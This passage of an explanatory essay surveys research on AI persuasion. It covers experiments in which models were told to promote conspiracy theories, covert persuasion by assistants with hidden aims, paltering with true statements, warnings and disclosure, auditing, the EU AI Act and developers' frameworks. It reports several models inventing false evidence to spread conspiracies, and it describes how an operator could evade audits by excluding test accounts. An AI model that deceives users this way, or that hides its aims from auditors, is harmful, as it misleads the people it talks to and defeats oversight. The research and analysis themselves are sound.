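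This reply works better for small effects than for large ones. If AI had moved whole electorates by several points, polls and results would probably have shown something unusual. Tadepalli found no such sign in the 2026 midterm elections, but his test relied on which party spent more on AI-made advertisements. Advertisements don't hold conversations, so the test has little bearing on chatbots.

If a campaign texted a million voters, it would get 17,000 replies and about 360 extra votes at the rates above. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained weeks later, so conversations held weeks before the election might yield only 120. An effect of this size could decide only an exceptionally close contest. It would also be almost impossible to detect, because the average effect on everyone contacted would be less than 0.04 percentage points. By the formula in the section on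 mirroring, a simple experiment would need about 31 million people in each group to detect it reliably.

The effect could be larger if people came to the agent themselves, because getting their attention would be much less of an obstacle. Huxiu warns that a company whose AI became the main way people search, shop and get political information could have great power even if each conversation had a small effect. The best evidence on this so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which regular use of an assistant with a hidden aim barely changed opinions.

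Persuasive AI could also do harm without changing votes. Simon thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon, and in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* he worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The Reddit experiment is a small example of how trust can suffer. Members who discovered that some of their opponents had been machines had reason to doubt the next stranger with a moving story, and counting deltas could not measure that doubt.

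Low response rates protect people less against fraud than against political persuasion. An election campaign needs thousands of votes, and most of the people it contacts will ignore it, but a fraudster can profit from the few who reply. If a model makes each conversation cheaper, fraudsters can afford to contact more people and spend longer on each, even if the model is no more persuasive than the workers it replaces.

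## Which protections work, and what do the rules require?

The protections with the best evidence are restricting what a model says and telling people its purpose. When researchers told a model to use only accurate claims, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. When they told people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, the chatbot had roughly half its usual effect. Neither protection works if whoever controls the chatbot wants to deceive. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is meant to achieve.

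### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, for example that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

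The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of checkable claims supporting the theory that the software rated as clearly false:

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
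| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence, and it was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, just like the version without safeguards.

There was no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in belief after a conversation about something else.

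The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement, while the model arguing for the theory flattered it.

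### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly changed how well it debunked them.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't do as instructed. In 14.8% of them it failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average effect in the remaining conversations must therefore have been about:

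(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

That is well below the standard model's 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model changing sides, but on these figures the change of sides explains a little less than half of the drop, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

The comparison is limited because the researchers recruited people for each experiment separately instead of assigning them at random to the two versions. They also did not preregister the third experiment, whose participants were about 11 years younger on average. But if these participants had simply been harder to persuade, the debunking should have weakened too.

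It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the instruction to be accurate and how much from removing the permission to lie. An operator whose prompt never permitted lying might gain less from adding that instruction.

An accuracy instruction would probably protect people less on most political questions than on conspiracy theories. A model that has to be accurate can offer little evidence that the moon landing was faked, but it can make plenty of accurate points for or against a bus lane. The instruction would usefully stop the council's chatbot from inventing passenger counts, but the chatbot could still be very persuasive.

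### Misleading people with true statements

Even the model instructed to be accurate raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average, and invented facts don't seem to explain the increase. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, and by about 11 points in the corresponding quarter of the first two experiments.

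Suppose the council's chatbot tells the shopkeeper that takings on a similar street rose by 3% in the year after a bus lane opened. This is true, but takings in the rest of the town rose by 8%. The shopkeeper will probably conclude that the bus lane helped trade, though the full figures suggest that the lane may have hurt it. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find no errors.

Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. To catch it, a checker has to work out which facts someone would need to judge the conclusion and which of those are missing. That is much harder than checking a number, and people can reasonably disagree about which facts are relevant.

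### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence. The results when the researchers told them to promote the theory were:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
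| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly declined in 15.6%. The abstract slightly overstates this as refusing "almost entirely", since the model complied about a fifth of the time. Still, people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less, although it was instructed to make them believe it more.

This shows that a developer can build a very capable model that resists such instructions, and that other leading developers hadn't done so by early 2026. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that lies have no special persuasive power.

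A refusal like GPT-5.2's comes from training, so the operator of a commercial chatbot can't remove it by editing the system prompt. But an operator who writes the system prompt can leave out an accuracy instruction, so that instruction protects users only when the developer builds it in at a level that operators can't override.

Someone who runs an open model writes the system prompt and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The first experiment shows how well such fine-tuning works, because it used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had fine-tuned to refuse as little as possible. Safeguards on commercial models can't prevent manipulation, but they do force a determined manipulator to use something else, which may be weaker or take more effort.

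### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory also got a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information. Then a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole conversation and the first model's instructions, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. The correction also more than reversed the effect in the second experiment.

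These conditions were close to ideal because the correction came within minutes, people learned that they had been misled, and the second model knew exactly what the first had said. After a real covert conversation, perhaps nobody would know that anything needed correcting. The second conversation may also have caused part of the drop simply by being persuasive, since debunking worked well even on people who had heard no false claims.

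The fourth experiment found another limit on the spread of false beliefs. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and both increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they believe, because sharing something false can embarrass them.

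### Warning people about persuasion

A warning could help people whatever model they are talking to, as long as they see it. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning a few sentences long in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

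In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models were instructed to change participants' minds. Warning participants about this reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

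The true reduction may be smaller than half. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced persuasion by 2.1 points. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two estimates differ because they weight topics differently. The percentage method may also exaggerate the benefit. If people without a warning happened to move unusually far on one topic, the warning would look more effective there, and the method would give that topic more weight.

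*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a British experiment, tested whether showing people a chatbot's instructions protects them better than only labelling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 people each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. A third saw no disclosure, a third saw an AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label alone did not reduce the shift, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI.

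People who had read the instructions argued back more. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. So if the council were honest, it would face more resistance and criticism. But some of this reaction may have been to the instruction to hide the aim, which an honest council wouldn't give, and the experiment can't show how much.

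The study also can't show how many people would have left at once, because participants had to exchange at least two messages. The disclosure was accurate because the researchers wrote it, but a campaign could describe its chatbot as a neutral guide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Disclosure seems to work less well in shopping. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got no warning or label, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people don't mind a sales pitch for a novel they might enjoy. Learning that a political argument is one-sided gives people a reason to look for the other side, but they can't tell from a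 "Sponsored" label whether a book is any good.

### When a warning makes people less well informed

All the political experiments above used models that argued for one side. A warning that makes people resist a misleading chatbot could also make them resist a truthful one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT might be biased against their party. A stronger version of this message added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other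 party.

Belief in the mistaken view, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by these amounts:

| Warning | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| AI may have biases, in no particular direction | about 1.17 |
| ChatGPT may be biased against your party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts and a photograph of Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken view, 22.1% gave it up completely after this warning, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's own opinions fell by 0.20.

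The warnings contained no false statements, but they left people further from the expert view. A politician could use the same method to try to get supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot. In this experiment, however, people kept listening. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and the correction kept most of its effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general warning about bias had no detectable effect, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked well. The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, while Orchinik and Rand warned them that somebody may have instructed the AI to manipulate them. People have more reason to resist a deliberate attempt to change their minds than an accidental slant. But the experiments also differed in their topics and models, and nobody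 has compared the two warnings directly.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI. They estimated a fall of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. They did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate corrections.

A warning on every chatbot could leave people worse informed, because it could weaken accurate conversations as well as misleading ones. Suppose nine conversations in ten move people 10 points towards the truth, and the tenth moves them 10 points away from it. The average gain is 8 points. A warning that halved the effect of every conversation would cut that gain to 4 points. Warning people only when a chatbot has been set up to persuade them avoids most of this problem, but it relies on operators to disclose that aim honestly.

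### Auditing a chatbot from the outside

If an operator won't disclose its aim, auditors may still be able to detect covert persuasion by sending the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watching for more politicised answers. Velez and colleagues propose this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, arguing that such persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes.

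Imagine that an auditor asks the council's chatbot the same 500 everyday questions in March and April. The bus lane comes up in 5 replies in March (1%) and 22 in April (4.4%). The rise is 3.4 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500 + 0.044 × 0.956 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.010, or 1 percentage point

A rise of more than three standard errors is very unlikely to be chance. The covert assistant mentioned universal basic income in the same share of conversations, 3.4%, so an audit of this size could catch an agent that raises its topic that rarely. But the audit would only show that the chatbot had changed, and the council might have updated the model or added a page about the bus lane to the material the chatbot draws on.

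A single audit is harder to interpret than a comparison over time, because ordinary chatbots also use persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports an audit of 6,000 simulated conversations on everyday subjects, in which models often tried to persuade without being instructed to, mostly through logical arguments and the way they framed information. Finding these techniques in a chatbot's replies is therefore not enough to show that somebody has given it a hidden aim.

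Personalised persuasion is harder to audit. The covert assistant argued against each user's own view, so its arguments for and against a basic income would largely have cancelled out, and an auditor who averaged the slant of its replies might have found almost none. Counting mentions of a basic income would work better, as would using test accounts with opposing views in their histories.

Even good test accounts can miss things because real users have months of conversations that an auditor can't easily imitate. An operator could also apply its instruction only to voters in one district or people who seem lonely, and exclude any account that looks like a test, such as one that sends 500 neat questions in a row. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. The logs would show much of what test accounts miss, but they contain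 users' private conversations. A regulator might instead inspect the system prompt and training records, and ask users to volunteer their transcripts.

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques are meant to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

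Under the Act, the distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulation can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate. This could matter for a chatbot that learned to manipulate from user ratings, as in the simulations by Williams and Carroll.

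The harm condition excludes much more from the ban. If the council's chatbot falsely tells the shopkeeper that every other trader supports the bus lane, it deceives her, but it is hard to see significant harm in her changing her mind about the lane. A chatbot that talks someone into sending their savings to a fraudster is a much clearer case of harm. Covert political persuasion falls between the two, and the text of the ban doesn't specify whether a changed vote counts as harm.

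Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure process harm, because developers can count a model's manipulative techniques before release.

The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and applies to the developers of the most capable models. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

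### What companies must disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must receive this information clearly and no later than their first interaction. The requirement does not apply when it is already obvious that the system is AI, or to some law enforcement systems. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

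The duty falls on the provider, a term the guidelines interpret broadly. A public authority that develops a chatbot and uses it under its own name is a provider, so a council in Poland that built its own bus lane chatbot would have to tell the shopkeeper that the chatbot is an AI. If the council used a company's finished product without modifying it, the duty would fall on the company. Someone who retrains another company's system and offers it under their own name also becomes a provider. The duty applies to providers outside the EU too if people in the EU are the intended users.

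The law therefore covers some people whom technical safeguards can't stop. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to the requirements of Article 5 or Article 50, so an operator who removes a model's refusals still breaks the law if the chatbot conceals that it is an AI. Enforcing these rules against fraudsters is harder, since someone using a false name is unlikely to add an AI label.

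Article 50 does not make the council reveal that its chatbot has instructions to argue for the bus lane. This gap matters because in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the AI label had no effect, but revealing the instructions halved persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which they say doesn't govern AI chatbots. It requires advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. If personal data is used to choose the audience, the advertisement must also explain the main criteria.

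### What the developers have committed to

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in where they cover persuasion in these documents.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe, large-scale harm. The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on the tests that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro.

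OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked category, which include that the harm be severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

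This reasoning is partly right. One persuasive conversation does little damage, and the correction experiments suggest that some of it can be reversed. But small effects on many people can add up, and a correction comes too late if someone has already acted on the belief, for example by voting or sending money.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said that the ability was not yet understood well enough to include in the policy's commitments. The company relied on its usage policy instead. In September 2025 it relaxed a broad ban on campaign material but continued to forbid deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters.

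These documents are a poor guide to what the models do. In the conspiracy experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted most often, even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Google had added a threshold for manipulation, but its Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, and nearly nine in ten of the model's claims were false. A threshold for severe harm determines when a company must take extra precautions with a model, but a model below it can still make false claims to one person about the moon landing, and a usage policy works only if the company notices the violation.
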